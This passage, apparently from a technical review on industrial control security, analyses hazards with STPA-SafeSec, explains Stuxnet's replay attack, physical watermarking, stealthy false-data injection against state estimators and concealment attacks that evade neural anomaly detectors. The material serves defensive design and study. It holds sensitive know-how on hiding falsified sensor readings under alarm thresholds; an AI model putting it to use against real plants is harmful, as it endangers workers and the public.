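Khan and Madnick recommend that the drive refuse such changes over the network. They also want the operator to have a paper list of critical speeds and an independent speed measurement from an encoder on the motor, with a camera pointed at its readout. If that reading disagrees with the control screen, the operator should shut the chiller down. They also trace the weakness to a management decision to allow this type of drive into the plant.

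No component in this loop uses machine learning. The wider control structure includes an energy management service that uses predictive analytics to recommend efficient operating points, but the analysis does not examine its recommendations.

A learned detector would have helped only if it had a trustworthy sensor. It would have received the same false value as the operator if it used the speed shown on the operator's screen, but it might have recognised the resonance from a separate vibration sensor. Once the plant has the independent encoder, though, subtracting the displayed speed from the encoder's reading is enough, without a trained model. Neither method would find the altered drive settings before the motor reached the harmful speed, but regularly comparing those settings with an approved copy could.

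### From control functions to components

An STPA control structure leaves out the cables, switches and radios that an intruder has to reach. STPA-SafeSec, which Friedberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore adds a second diagram. The control layer shows the functions, as in ordinary STPA, and the added component layer shows the devices and connections that carry them out. Analysts link the two layers so they can trace a vulnerable device to the commands it could affect, or a dangerous command to the devices that need protection.

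Friedberg and colleagues applied the method to a microgrid, a small grid with its own generation, that operators keep in step with the main grid. When the two are in step, their alternating voltages rise and fall together, and a breaker can safely connect them. Closing the breaker when they are out of step can damage equipment by causing a rush of current and a sudden twist on the generator shaft. In STPA terms, this is an unsafe control action, and so is a change in generator speed that pulls the microgrid out of step just before the breaker closes.

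To keep the two in step, a controller has to compare voltages measured on both sides at the same instant. In a 50 Hz grid, a clock error of one millisecond shifts the apparent angle between the voltages by 18 degrees. The control layer can show that angle as one feedback arrow. A component layer can also show the measuring devices, their clocks and the network between them. An attacker might interfere with any of these.

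The microgrid analysis didn't involve a learned component. A detector trained on the angle, the local frequency and the generator's load might flag a shifted angle as inconsistent with the other two. But if it used the same faulty clock, it could also flag correct measurements as false.

In *Application of STPA-SafeSec for a cyber-attack impact analysis of NPPs*, Shin, Choi and colleagues (2021) applied STPA-SafeSec to a nuclear testbed at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. The testbed reproduces part of a condensate system, which turns the steam leaving the turbine back into water. It connects a physical tank, level sensor, valve, pump and PLC to a simulator of the whole plant. The PLC opens the valve to lower the tank's water level and runs the pump to raise it. An operator's panel supplies the setpoint.

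The equipment resembles the example tank, but the loss is different. The only loss Shin and colleagues consider is an emergency shutdown of a reactor that was running normally. They exclude a failure to shut down because the condensate system can't stop the control rods from moving. Their analysis therefore treats the trip that protects the turbine from a high water level as the loss to prevent.

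The analysis lists eleven hazardous control actions, including a valve that doesn't open, a pump that runs at the wrong time or not at all, a changed setpoint and a falsified level. Several entries also include the cause, such as a change in water level "due to modification of the set-point". Listing causes this way means adding a row to the table for every new way to mislead the PLC, even though the resulting command to the pump is the same.

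Shin and colleagues suggest taking hazards partly from a plant's probabilistic safety assessment, which calculates how chance failures combine to cause an accident. This saves work but can carry over the omissions that Wright and colleagues describe, because the assessors may have dropped combinations of failures that only an attacker would cause. Shin and colleagues also propose comparing the assessment's hazards with those from STPA, which should catch some of these omissions.

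The component layer has seven nodes: the PLC, valve, pump, sensor, panel, network switch and simulator. For each one, the analysts ask whether an attacker could forge data or commands inside it, alter messages on the network, change its logic or overload it. Forged commands or altered messages could make the pump run incorrectly, and an overload could stop it from running when needed.

The published table links overload only to the valve and the pump. But if an attacker overloaded the path carrying the level readings, the PLC might keep acting on an old value, as it does when the example tank's sensor freezes at 700 mm. An analyst reusing the table should add that case. The scenario tree contains only the scenarios the analysts thought of, so Shin and colleagues go too far in claiming that effective measures against the whole tree would make the entire system safe.

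Researchers can attack the testbed through a connection for a tester's computer, but the article gives only the results of the analysis. It leaves for later work whether those results hold on an actual condensate system, and it gives no measured time from a false reading to a trip.

The condensate loop also had no learned component, but the component layer helps to show what a detector could have added. A changed setpoint travels from the panel through the switch to the PLC, so a detector on the switch could flag an unusual value. The level sensor, however, sends its readings straight to the PLC. If an intruder falsifies a reading on that path, the switch carries only the PLC's copy of the false value, and a detector there would have to infer the true level from other information, such as how long the pump had been running. If the detector's alarm could trip the plant, a false alarm would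 itself cause the loss.

### A reactor controller built from digital twins

The Korean PLC followed a fixed program, but in an experiment by Georgia Tech and Idaho National Laboratory, trained models did part of a controller's work. *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023) describes a testbed that connects a simulated pressurised water reactor to a real PLC and an autonomous control system. The control system consists of digital twins, models that track a plant or a piece of equipment using its data.

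The design called for four twins. One detects malfunctions from 70 plant variables, and another chooses the control response. The other two monitor a steam generator, where reactor heat boils water for the turbine. A classifier decides whether the generator is in a steady state or changing, and a forecaster predicts its readings. The researchers left out the twin that chooses the response, reasoning that its actions could be inferred from the outputs of the others. The experiment therefore measured wrong predictions, and any resulting unsafe control actions can only be inferred.

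The researchers built the system twice, once with models they tuned by hand and once with models that software selected and tuned. In each version, they attacked the training data, the live data and the models for each of three twins, making 18 attacks in total. They assumed the attacker was an insider who had complete knowledge of the control system and a wired connection to the internal network during a reactor outage.

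In the attack on training data, the researchers replaced the recorded feedwater flow to the steam generator with its maximum value and let the twins retrain. The malfunction detector and the classifier hardly changed, but the forecaster became much worse.

| Version | Plant state | Average forecast error before | Average forecast error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | Steady | 0.2023 | Below 3.25 |
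| Hand-tuned | Changing power | 0.1992 | 5.0167 |
| Automatically tuned | Steady | 0.0166 | 3.2476 |
| Automatically tuned | Changing power | 0.0138 | 7.1770 |

The report gives no unit for these errors. It describes the last case as an overprediction of 210 kg/s, which is hard to reconcile with an average error of 7.18 if that is also in kg/s. The ratios are easier to interpret. When the power was changing, the error grew about 25-fold in the hand-tuned version and about 520-fold in the automatically tuned one, which had been far more accurate at first.

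The hand-tuned forecaster predicted too little flow, so a controller that relied on it might add feedwater to a steam generator that already had enough and fill it completely. The automatically tuned forecaster predicted too much, so a controller might hold back water until the steam generator ran dry. Either error could also trip the reactor.

Spirito and Lamb expect relief valves, injection systems and a second steam generator to compensate. They write that an attacker would also have to defeat the safety systems to cause a serious loss of fuel cooling, and they think the most plausible result is a shutdown and an investigation. That judgement is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it because no twin was selecting control actions.

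The system already included a learned detector, but it did not report the problem because it monitored the plant for malfunctions, and the plant was working normally. The fault was in the forecaster. Finding it would require the control system to monitor the residual between forecast and measured flow, or an engineer to test the retrained model on a protected recording from before the outage.

The attack on live data falsified the position of the feedwater control valve. Spirito and Lamb report that this could lead to an unnecessary reactor trip, and they rate live data as a high risk in both versions. Attacks on the stored models had less effect, partly because retraining tends to overwrite the changes.

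A journal article on the same experiment, *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, concludes that the two versions showed similar resilience, "proving that neither is inherently more secure". "Proving" is too strong for ratings of low, medium and high on one simulated plant. The laboratory's report also rates the attack on training data as high-risk for the hand-tuned version but not for the automatically tuned one, even though the latter's forecasts were further off. A safer conclusion is that both versions relied on the same database and live readings, and neither tuning method protected them.

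The report's later chapters, on hidden triggers and reprogrammed models, discuss hypothetical cases. One passage refers to "the dataset you shared earlier", which suggests that a chatbot drafted part of the text and nobody edited it. The measured errors in the table come from the chapters on the experiment.

### Searching for unsafe actions by computer

A human team can follow only a few unsafe control actions all the way to a consequence. Sandia National Laboratories is building a tool called ARCADE that tries them automatically on a plant simulator. Hahn (2026), in *ARCADE & Tier 1 Analysis*, presents it as a response to US nuclear guidance that asks for an evaluation of every potential attack sequence leading to a serious consequence. That is a very large task. The number of ways to choose five actions from a hundred is

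100! / (95! × 5!) = 75,287,520

and this ignores the order and timing of the five.

ARCADE starts with the plant in a steady state. It issues one command at a time, across each device's physical range, and records how far and how fast the plant's variables move. It is then meant to test the most disruptive commands further by withholding them, shifting their timing or changing their duration. After that, it would look for commands whose effects reinforce each other, simulate them together and vary the gap between them. The version Hahn describes can search through commands that cause harm when given and can simulate withheld commands, but searches over timing and duration are still planned.

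Hahn calls STPA "context and human driven", and context is hard to automate. If the example tank's inlet is opened at 550 mm and nothing closes it, the tank overflows after 99 minutes, compared with less than two minutes at 1,090 mm. A search that starts from one steady level tests the command in only one context. Testing more starting levels, delays and durations multiplies the number of runs.

ARCADE saves time by pursuing the commands that have a strong effect, so it could miss some attacks. For example, blocking the tank's float switch while the level is 700 mm has no visible effect, but if the intruder later freezes the level reading during a fill, the tank overflows. A search that kept only actions with an immediate effect would discard the blocked switch before trying the two actions together. Hahn lists checking whether the search method is complete as future work.

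The tool has led to one trial redesign, on Asherah, a simulated reactor that the Korean testbed also uses. The search found that an attacker could cause harm by opening the pressuriser's relief valve. Sandia added a rupture disc, a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure, in line with the valve. The disc holds if an attacker opens the valve at normal pressure, but bursts and releases the pressure if it rises too far. In simulation, the change prevented harm from that single action. Hahn cautions that it might not meet a plant's operating requirements, and that Asherah is not a qualified plant simulator.

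Asherah has no learned controller, but the rupture disc would work the same way if a learned controller opened the valve by mistake. A learned detector would help only if it detected the open valve and someone or something then closed it. Searching for a learned controller's mistakes would be harder than searching for bad commands. Some models' outputs depend on earlier readings as well as the current one, so the search would have to vary the recent readings too.

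A formal safety proof tries to cover every sequence of events at once. Researchers have applied formal methods to the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working water plant in Singapore. If an attacker controls part of such a plant, a proof has to state which parts the attacker can change and which still work as designed.

Suppose an intruder controls both the level reading and the PLC's program in the example tank. An engineer can still prove that the tank never overflows, provided that the float switch senses the water correctly, the valve closes promptly on its signal and nobody can override it. If any of these assumptions is false, the proof no longer applies. The proof also doesn't cover the second hazard, the tank running empty, because the intruder can keep the inlet closed. Trusting a learned detector as well would mean assuming that it recognises every attack in time,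 which a good score on test data cannot establish.

### What a testbed can measure

Testbeds are useful for showing how an attack works. In the reactor experiment, altering one column of training data badly distorted a forecast without triggering the malfunction detector. An engineer designing a similar system can use that finding even if the exact errors would differ.

Error rates are much harder to apply to a real plant. In the reactor experiment, the basic training data consisted of seven hours of the same one-hour cycle, with 30 minutes at full power, 15 at 70 per cent and 15 at full power again. A working plant also goes through seasons, repairs, sensor recalibration and years of wear.

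Seven hours is also too short to measure a low false alarm rate. If a detector raised no false alarms in seven hours of normal operation, the true rate could still be as high as about ten a day, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. A test of that length can't distinguish ten false alarms a day from one a month, a difference that would matter to an operator.

Labels are another source of error, because researchers need to know which readings are abnormal to score a detector. Spirito and Lamb judged their malfunction detectors largely by the share of the training data that each one flagged. The two versions flagged 1.744 and 1.718 per cent, close to the true share of 1.712 per cent, but a detector could flag the right number of readings and still pick the wrong ones.

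Even with an exact record of the attack, it may be unclear which minutes to label as abnormal. Suppose an intruder freezes the example tank's reading at 700 mm during a fill and stops after 36 minutes, when the true level is 900 mm. The PLC then receives the true reading and closes the inlet, and the level returns to 800 mm after 4.5 minutes. An alarm during those 4.5 minutes is false if the labels are based on the intruder's actions, but correct if they are based on the water level. Two research teams could therefore publish different error rates for the same detector on the same recording.

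Test recordings also contain far more attacks than a plant is likely to experience. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of readings from attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal ones. If a tenth of the test readings come from attacks, about 91 per cent of its alarms are genuine. In a plant where one reading in 100,000 comes from an attack, the same error rates mean that fewer than one alarm in a thousand is genuine, and operators would soon learn to ignore the detector.

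A plant can measure its own false alarm rate by running the detector as an outside monitor for several months before connecting its output to anything. Because the plant may never be attacked, it still has to rely on testbeds and simulators to measure how often the detector misses attacks.

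## What does replaying old sensor readings achieve?

Testbeds can only suggest what an attacker would do to a working plant, but Stuxnet targeted a real one, the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. An antivirus company identified the malware in 2010. One version disturbed the process while sending the plant's controllers and screens a short recording of earlier, normal readings. Engineers call this a replay attack, which is a simple form of false data injection because the attacker copies the false values instead of calculating them.

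### What the investigators found

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attacks on the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich the uranium gas. The earlier attack raised the gas pressure inside them, and the later one changed their speed. Langner worked from the malware's code and from pictures of the control room. This evidence shows what the attackers intended but not how much damage they did. He had no information on how many controllers the malware infected, and he writes that the problems inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause.

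The recording was part of the pressure attack. Iran's centrifuges broke often, so the plant had a protection system that closed valves around a failing machine so the rest could keep running. Closing off several machines in the same group, or stage, raises the pressure in the others, which is why each stage had an exhaust valve to release the excess gas.

In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues traced the attack for the security company Symantec. The code first waited for the process to settle, which could take about 30 days. Certain valves had to stay unchanged for 300 snapshots in a row, and most of the related pressure readings had to be in their expected range. The code then recorded the PLC's inputs, began replaying them and closed the valves on most of the centrifuges in six groups. It could wait up to two hours for the pressure to change.

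According to Langner, the recording lasted 21 seconds, so it would have repeated more than 300 times in two hours. It supplied the operators' screens and any alarm software. The plant's own program also kept running on the recorded inputs, while the attack code discarded the program's commands. The findings of Langner's consultancy, the Langner Group, largely match Symantec's, except on what some of the valves did.

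The replay hid the attack only while it was running, so any later damage had to look like an ordinary malfunction. In *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), the Institute for Science and International Security suggests that attacking only a third of the groups could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious.

Many accounts also describe the speed attack as a replay. The attack raised the centrifuges from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them to 120 before speeding them up again. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) describes code that played back earlier speeds to the supervisory software. Langner disputes this because he found that the attack suspended the PLC's normal program, so the speeds in its memory stopped updating and any display would have kept showing the last normal values. In both accounts,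 an operator would have seen normal speeds.

### One recording, several false process models

In STPA terms, the loss in the pressure attack is damaged centrifuges, and the hazard is gas pressure higher than the spinning rotors can withstand. The table presents Langner's account as a loss scenario.

| Controller | Feedback during the attack | Safe action not given |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Recorded readings on the screen | Shut down the affected machines |
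| Protection program in the PLC | The same recorded readings | Close the main gas feed |
| Pressure controller for each stage | True signal, converted with a false calibration | Open the exhaust valve |

In all three process models, the pressure was normal while the true pressure was rising. The false calibration in the last row is Langner's best explanation, though he notes some uncertainty.

Normally the operator and the protective logic can catch each other's mistakes. Here both relied on the same feedback, so one recording misled both. *Identification and Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities in Industrial Control Systems* (Khan, 2019) describes gas turbine scenarios that take the attacker more work. In one, the attacker misleads the turbine controller and separately reprograms the protection system's temperature limits. Replaying old readings at a shared input makes that second step unnecessary.

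In *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems*, Nourian and Madnick (2018) analyzed Stuxnet with CAST, a relative of STPA for investigating past accidents. They identified 35 weaknesses in the plant's control loops. A central weakness was that nothing checked whether the results reported to the controllers were true. They also noted that Stuxnet could have delayed the readings instead of falsifying them.

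Nourian and Madnick recommend secure channels between sensors and controllers. These would not have stopped the pressure attack, because the attack code was already inside the PLC, where such a channel ends. They also propose a checker that simulates each requested operation and compares the result with the reported readings. This is the same residual check, and if the plant is steady, the simulation will predict much the same values as the recording contains. More usefully, they recommend that some checks be independent of the normal control path, although they give little detail on how to build them.

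Their account of the attack is less precise than Langner's. They treat the two versions as one, describe a recording of a full operating cycle, and write that most of the centrifuges broke down, which Langner's evidence doesn't establish. The analysis was also done after the attack, as Khan and Madnick point out. It shows that the method can explain Stuxnet, but not that a team using it in 2005 would have predicted the attack.

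### Why a recording looks normal

Neither Langner nor Symantec describes a learned detector at Natanz, but one that took its data from the infected PLC would have received the same 21-second recording as the operators. It probably would not have raised an alarm, because the recording consisted of normal readings, with the right noise and the right relationships between sensors. A detector that uses only the readings will give a replayed stretch the same score as the original, so a stretch that raised no alarm the first time will not raise one when it is replayed.

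A replay may be detectable when the recording begins or starts over, because the reading may jump. An attacker can make these jumps small by waiting for a steady process, as Stuxnet's code did. Exact repetition is another clue, since real sensor noise rarely repeats every 21 seconds. An engineer could add a simple check for repetition, but an attacker could defeat it by making a longer recording.

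To detect replays more reliably, a detector needs information that has changed since the attacker made the recording, such as a new setpoint, a heavier load or the season. River temperatures recorded in July, for example, are too high for January. The detector can also look for the effects of known disturbances. If the pressure always dips when a large pump starts, readings that show no dip at that moment are suspicious.

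Live readings from other sensors can also expose the replayed ones as false. Khan describes the physical environment as a communication medium because pieces of equipment affect each other even when no cable connects them. Langner believes that staff at Natanz could have heard the centrifuges slow down and speed up if they had taken off their ear protection.

### A changed limit on the example tank

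Suppose an intruder records one full cycle of the example tank's level readings, with 54 minutes of filling and 13.5 of draining. Later, as a fill begins at 500 mm, the intruder replays the recording and holds the inlet open regardless of the PLC's commands. After 54 minutes, the PLC commands the inlet to close, just as the recorded level starts to fall. The detector compares the PLC's commands with the recorded levels and finds that they agree. The water keeps rising, and if the float switch fails, the tank overflows after 108 minutes, while the screen shows a normal fill at 725 mm.

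Suppose the operator had lowered the PLC's upper limit from 800 to 750 mm before this fill. The PLC orders the inlet to close after 45 minutes, when the recorded level reaches 750 mm. With the inlet closed, the detector predicts that the level will fall to 727.8 mm a minute later. But the intruder made the recording under the old limit, so the next reading is 755.6 mm. The residual is 27.8 mm, above the 10 mm threshold, and the alarm comes 62 minutes before the overflow.

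This check works only if the detector receives the PLC's actual command. If the detector used the valve's reported position instead, and the intruder replayed a recording of that too, it would receive readings of an open valve and a rising level, which are consistent with each other.

A changed load can be harder to notice. If the downstream process now draws 2.2 m³/h and a flow meter the intruder can't reach reports it, each residual is about 2.2 mm, well below the threshold. But the difference adds up to 120 mm over a 54-minute fill, so a detector that accumulates residuals could detect the change.

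### Adding a random signal

An operator might not change a limit during an attack. Mo and Sinopoli therefore proposed, in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009), that the controller make small, unpredictable changes of its own and check that their effects appear in the readings. Engineers now call this physical watermarking.

Mo and Sinopoli considered an attacker who can disturb the process and replace every sensor reading, but only with old data. They showed that in many ordinary control systems, the alarm rate during a replay settles back to the usual false alarm rate. The controller's estimate of the process gradually adjusts to the recording, and the residuals look normal again.

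In their defence, the controller sends

u(k) = u*(k) + d(k)

where u*(k) is the command it would have sent anyway at step k, and d(k) is a small random number with an average of zero and a variance of σ². In a simple process where one unit of command changes the next reading by b, the random part changes it by b × d(k). The detector knows d(k) and includes this effect in the expected value. If the readings are true, the effect cancels out and only noise remains. If they come from a recording made T steps earlier, they contain the effect of an old random number instead:

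residual = noise + b × [d(k − T) − d(k)]

The two random numbers are unrelated, so the variance of the residual grows by 2b²σ². The detector looks for that growth.

The random signal makes control less accurate because it keeps pushing the process slightly away from its best course. Mo and Sinopoli used a penalty that combines squared deviations from the target with squared control effort, and found that the signal increases this penalty by an amount proportional to σ². Doubling the size of the signal therefore quadruples both the added penalty and the growth in the residual's variance.

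A weak signal also takes time to reveal a replay. Suppose the residuals are normally distributed, the signal's typical effect on a reading (bσ) is half their usual standard deviation, and the alarm threshold is three times that standard deviation. False alarms then occur about once in 370 readings, and alarms during a replay about once in 70. With one reading a minute, the first alarm would take over an hour on average. Combining residuals over many readings would usually detect the replay sooner than waiting for a single large one.

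The example tank's valve can only open or close, so its PLC would need a cruder signal, such as closing the inlet for one minute at a random point in each fill. The true level would fall by 22.2 mm in that minute, while an old recording would typically show a rise of 5.6 mm, giving the same 27.8 mm residual as the changed limit. Each closure would make a fill five minutes longer and add wear to the valve. Two closures could also be more than two hours apart, which is long enough for a tank filling from 500 mm to overflow, since that takes 108 minutes. A second closure in each fill would shorten the gap but add another five minutes.

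The method fails if the attacker can read the random signal and knows its effect. An intruder who sees the PLC's command to close the inlet can subtract 27.8 mm from the recorded levels from that minute on, which returns the residual to zero. This intruder is altering data rather than just replaying it, and could also calculate false values that stay under the threshold.

Stuxnet's 21-second recording would not have contained the right response to a random signal sent by the PLC's program, so a check for that response might have exposed the replay. But Stuxnet's code sat between the program and all the PLC's inputs and outputs, so it could have read the signal. The attackers could have rewritten the code to add the response, or to block the alarm if the check ran on the same PLC.

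### What has to stay independent

A learned detector can expose a replay only if it receives at least one relevant measurement that the attacker can't replace. If the attacker is inside the PLC, that measurement has to reach the detector without passing through the PLC. Data from the supervisory system or the historian is not independent if those systems get their values from the same PLC.

In the first tank attack, a second level sensor wired directly to the detector would be enough to reveal the replay. When the PLC orders the inlet to close after 54 minutes, the recorded level starts to fall while the second sensor's reading keeps rising. Within a minute they differ by 27.8 mm, with 53 minutes left before the overflow. As with the chiller's encoder, the detector would only have to subtract one reading from the other. A learned detector is more useful where a second sensor is impractical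 and engineers have to infer a pressure or level from vibration, motor current or flow. At least some of those readings still need their own path to the detector.

If the detector relies on commands, as it did with the changed limit and the random closures, it needs a trustworthy record of them. An infected PLC could report one command and send another. In that case the detector would need a separate measurement of what the valve did.

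The response also needs a path that avoids the infected controller, because an alarm sent through it may never reach the operator and a stop command may never reach the valve. Khan's remedy for a fire sprinkler with a misled controller is to keep a maintained fire extinguisher in the building. The equivalent for the tank is an alarm on a separate line and an inlet valve that the operator can close by hand.

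## How much harm can false readings do without raising an alarm?

An intruder who calculates false readings, instead of replaying old ones as Stuxnet did, can keep every residual just inside the alarm threshold. The difference between the true and reported values is then a hidden error. A designer who can't rule out such an intruder can still ask how large that error can get without raising an alarm, and whether the plant can tolerate it. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina et al., 2016) addresses this problem.

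### Five millimetres a minute

Suppose the example tank is filling and the water level is 767 mm. Engineers have lowered the residual detector's threshold from 10 to 5 mm so that it catches a frozen sensor. The detector predicts each reading from the last reported one. With the inlet open, it predicts a rise of 5.6 mm, so it accepts any rise between 0.6 and 10.6 mm.

The intruder reports a rise of 0.6 mm every minute. Each residual is −5 mm, which is within the limit. The next prediction then starts from the false reading, so the earlier error drops out of the calculation and the intruder can add another 5 mm:

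largest hidden error = threshold × number of readings

After 60 minutes the hidden error is 300 mm. The PLC commands the inlet to close when the reported level reaches 800 mm, but by then the water is passing 1,100 mm and overflowing. A working float switch would have stopped the fill at 1,000 mm.

Starting later in the fill only delays the overflow. If the intruder begins at 780 mm, the reported level reaches 800 mm after 36 minutes, when the true level is 980 mm, and the PLC closes the inlet in time. But the 180 mm error remains, and the intruder can add to it while the tank drains. The tank overflows during the next fill, about 118 minutes after the attack began.

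A lower threshold also only delays the intruder. With a 1 mm threshold, the intruder needs five hours to build up the same 300 mm, and the operator gets more false alarms.

The intruder can also report a water level higher than the real one. If the false readings begin as the tank starts to drain from 800 mm, the tank runs dry after about 110 minutes, while the screen shows roughly 550 mm. The float switch can't prevent this because it only closes the inlet.

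The first section's candidate requirement, a timer that closes the inlet after 60 minutes of filling, at first does better than the detector. When the level reaches 767 mm, the fill has already lasted 48 minutes, so the timer stops it 12 minutes later at 833 mm. But the intruder keeps under-reporting the level, so the PLC soon starts another fill with the tank fuller than it appears, and the tank overflows after two hours instead of one. The timer would work better if it also raised an alarm, since a fill longer than 60 minutes is a sign of trouble.

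### A running balance of the water

The detector permits so much because it starts from the reading of the sensor it is checking. An engineer could instead start from a trusted level and keep a running mass balance, adding the measured inflow minus the measured outflow, divided by the floor area. The detector would then compare this calculated level with the reported one and allow a difference of 50 mm.

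That threshold is ten times looser, but an intruder can use it only once. If the reported level is 50 mm too low, the PLC closes the inlet at a true level of 850 mm, and the hidden error can't grow any further.

The weakness is in the flow meters. If the inflow meter reads 1 per cent high, the balance accumulates an error of 0.025 m³, or 16.7 mm of level, for every hour of filling. After three hours of filling, the error reaches 50 mm and causes a false alarm. In normal operation the inlet is open four-fifths of the time, so the alarm comes after three and three-quarter hours.

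A meter that reads 1 per cent low is worse, because the calculated level then lags behind the actual water level. An intruder who reports values that match the calculation also hides this lag, so the hidden error passes 50 mm and keeps growing without raising an alarm. The 850 mm cap therefore depends on the meters being accurate as well as secure.

Resetting the balance every three hours can stop the false alarms, but the reset has to use an independent measurement, such as a reading from a sight glass on the side of the tank. If it uses the reported level, the intruder can add another 50 mm of error after each reset without raising an alarm, and the hidden error can reach 300 mm after the fifth.

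A compromise is to correct the balance by 1 per cent of the residual every minute. The effect of a meter that reads 1 per cent high then levels off at no more than 28 mm, which is too small to cause an alarm. But the intruder can then add 0.5 mm a minute to the initial 50 mm. The table compares the three designs, and its first two columns assume accurate meters.

| Detector | Largest hidden error after 1 hour | After 8 hours | Effect of an inflow meter that reads 1% high |
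|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts from the last reported level, allows 5 mm | 300 mm | Tank has overflowed | No alarm |
| Running balance, allows 50 mm | 50 mm | 50 mm | False alarm after 3 hours of filling |
| Balance corrected by 1% a minute, allows 50 mm | 80 mm | 290 mm | No alarm |

Trained models have the same problem if they predict the next reading from a short run of recent ones. A more accurate model lets engineers set a lower threshold, which slows the attack, but an intruder who rewrites all the recent readings still chooses the readings that each prediction is based on.

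### False readings that fit the whole grid

A power grid has far more sensors than the tank, and its control centre uses them to check each other. A program called a state estimator takes the measured power flows and finds the set of voltage angles that fits them best. In the linear version, the measurements are

z = Hx + noise

where x is the state of the grid (the voltage angles) and H is a matrix that engineers build from the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. The estimator calculates the best-fitting state, x̂, and compares the measurements with the values that x̂ implies:

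residual = z − Hx̂

A broken meter disagrees with the others and produces a large residual. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that some combinations of false values leave no such trace. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimated state by c and adds the false vector a = Hc to the measurements. The estimator fits the altered measurements exactly as well as the originals and returns x̂ + c. The residual becomes

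(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what it was before. There is no threshold to stay under, since the size of c makes no difference to this test.

In a hypothetical example, three meters on a power line measure the same flow of about 100 MW and read 101, 99 and 100 MW. The best estimate is their average, 100 MW, and the residuals are 1, −1 and 0 MW. An attacker who adds 20 MW to all three readings raises the estimate to 120 MW and leaves the residuals unchanged. If the attacker can alter only two meters, the readings become 121, 119 and 100 MW. The estimate is then 113.3 MW, and the third meter's residual of −13.3 MW reveals the attack.

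The attacker therefore needs to know H and to control every meter for which a is not zero. If the meters the attacker can't alter are enough to determine the state, any shift c would require changing at least one of them, so the attack can't stay hidden from the residual test. A designer can check this on paper by removing the unprotected meters from H and testing whether the remaining ones still give a unique x.

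The result is exact only for the linear model. A real grid's equations are nonlinear, so a large shift calculated from H may leave some residual. The result also does not cover physical harm, which requires someone to act on the false estimate, perhaps by loading a line further because it appears to have spare capacity.

H describes which combinations of flows are physically possible, but not which are likely at three in the morning or how fast a town's demand usually rises. A learned detector can add this information, so it might flag a sudden 20 MW increase even though all the meters agree on it. It would probably be worse at detecting a false state copied from an ordinary busy day, or one that shifts a little every few minutes. The detector makes a plausible false state harder to construct, but without new measurements it can't distinguish one from a true state.

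*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts to evade both kinds of check. One framework, ConAML, calculates false data for power grids and water treatment that fool a trained model while obeying linear physical constraints. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train attackers to disturb the automatic controls that hold a grid's frequency steady. These studies all used simulations, so they show that such false data exist but not that anyone could deliver them to a working control centre.

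### Hiding an attack on a water network

On the invented line, an attacker who controlled two of the three meters was worse off than one who controlled all three. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) measured how much control an attacker needs when the detector is a neural network.

The detector was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal readings, which reproduces abnormal ones less accurately. The detector squared each sensor's error, averaged the squares over all sensors and raised an alarm when a short running average of the result passed a threshold.

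Erba and colleagues used two datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulated water distribution network, with 43 sensor values every 15 minutes and 14 attacks. WADI comes from a working testbed in Singapore, with 82 values every second and 15 attacks. Before any concealment, the detector flagged 60 per cent of the readings taken during attacks on BATADAL and 68 per cent on WADI (this share is called recall, and equals one minus the missed detection rate). The false alarm rate was about 1 per cent on both.

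The assumed attacker sits between the PLCs and the supervisory system, where the detector gets its data. A separate manipulation of pumps or valves disturbs the process, and the false readings hide it from the detector and the operator. The false readings don't disturb the process themselves, because the PLCs still receive the true ones. On the example tank, by contrast, one false level reading both caused the PLC to act wrongly and avoided triggering the detector.

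The team compared three ways of hiding the attack. The simplest was to replay readings from the same hour on an earlier day. The second required full knowledge of the detector, including its thresholds, and a copy of it to test false readings on. In the third, the attacker knew only that the detector was a neural network of this general type, and eavesdropped on normal traffic to train another autoencoder that turned abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

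The table gives the detector's recall, so a lower figure means a better-hidden attack.

| Data | Sensors the attacker can change | No concealment | Replay | Full knowledge of the detector | Almost no knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | All 43 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL | 25 of 43 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| BATADAL | Those on one PLC | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI | All 82 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
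| WADI | 4 of 82 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI | Those on one PLC | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

When attackers controlled every sensor, replaying old readings evaded detection at least as well as using machine learning. When they controlled only 25 of the 43 BATADAL sensors, replay made the attack easier to detect, raising the detector's recall to 0.94, because the replayed tank levels no longer matched the current pump flows. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails when the attacker controls less than about 95 per cent of the sensors, but in their own results, replaying one PLC's sensors cut recall on BATADAL from 0.60 to 0.36.

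The calculated readings needed far less access. Falsifying four of the 82 sensors reduced recall on WADI to 0.12, although the researchers chose the four that helped the attacker most in each case. An intruder is more likely to be limited to the sensors connected to one hacked PLC. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector also reduced recall to 0.12 using only those sensors.

In these tests, the attacker with almost no knowledge could still read all the sensor traffic. When that attacker could read only one PLC's sensors, recall was 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI. Limiting the attacker's training data helped the defender somewhat. With 5 per cent of the normal BATADAL data, the attacker could reduce recall only to 0.22, instead of 0.14. For WADI, the paper reports both 0.24 and 0.50 for the same test.

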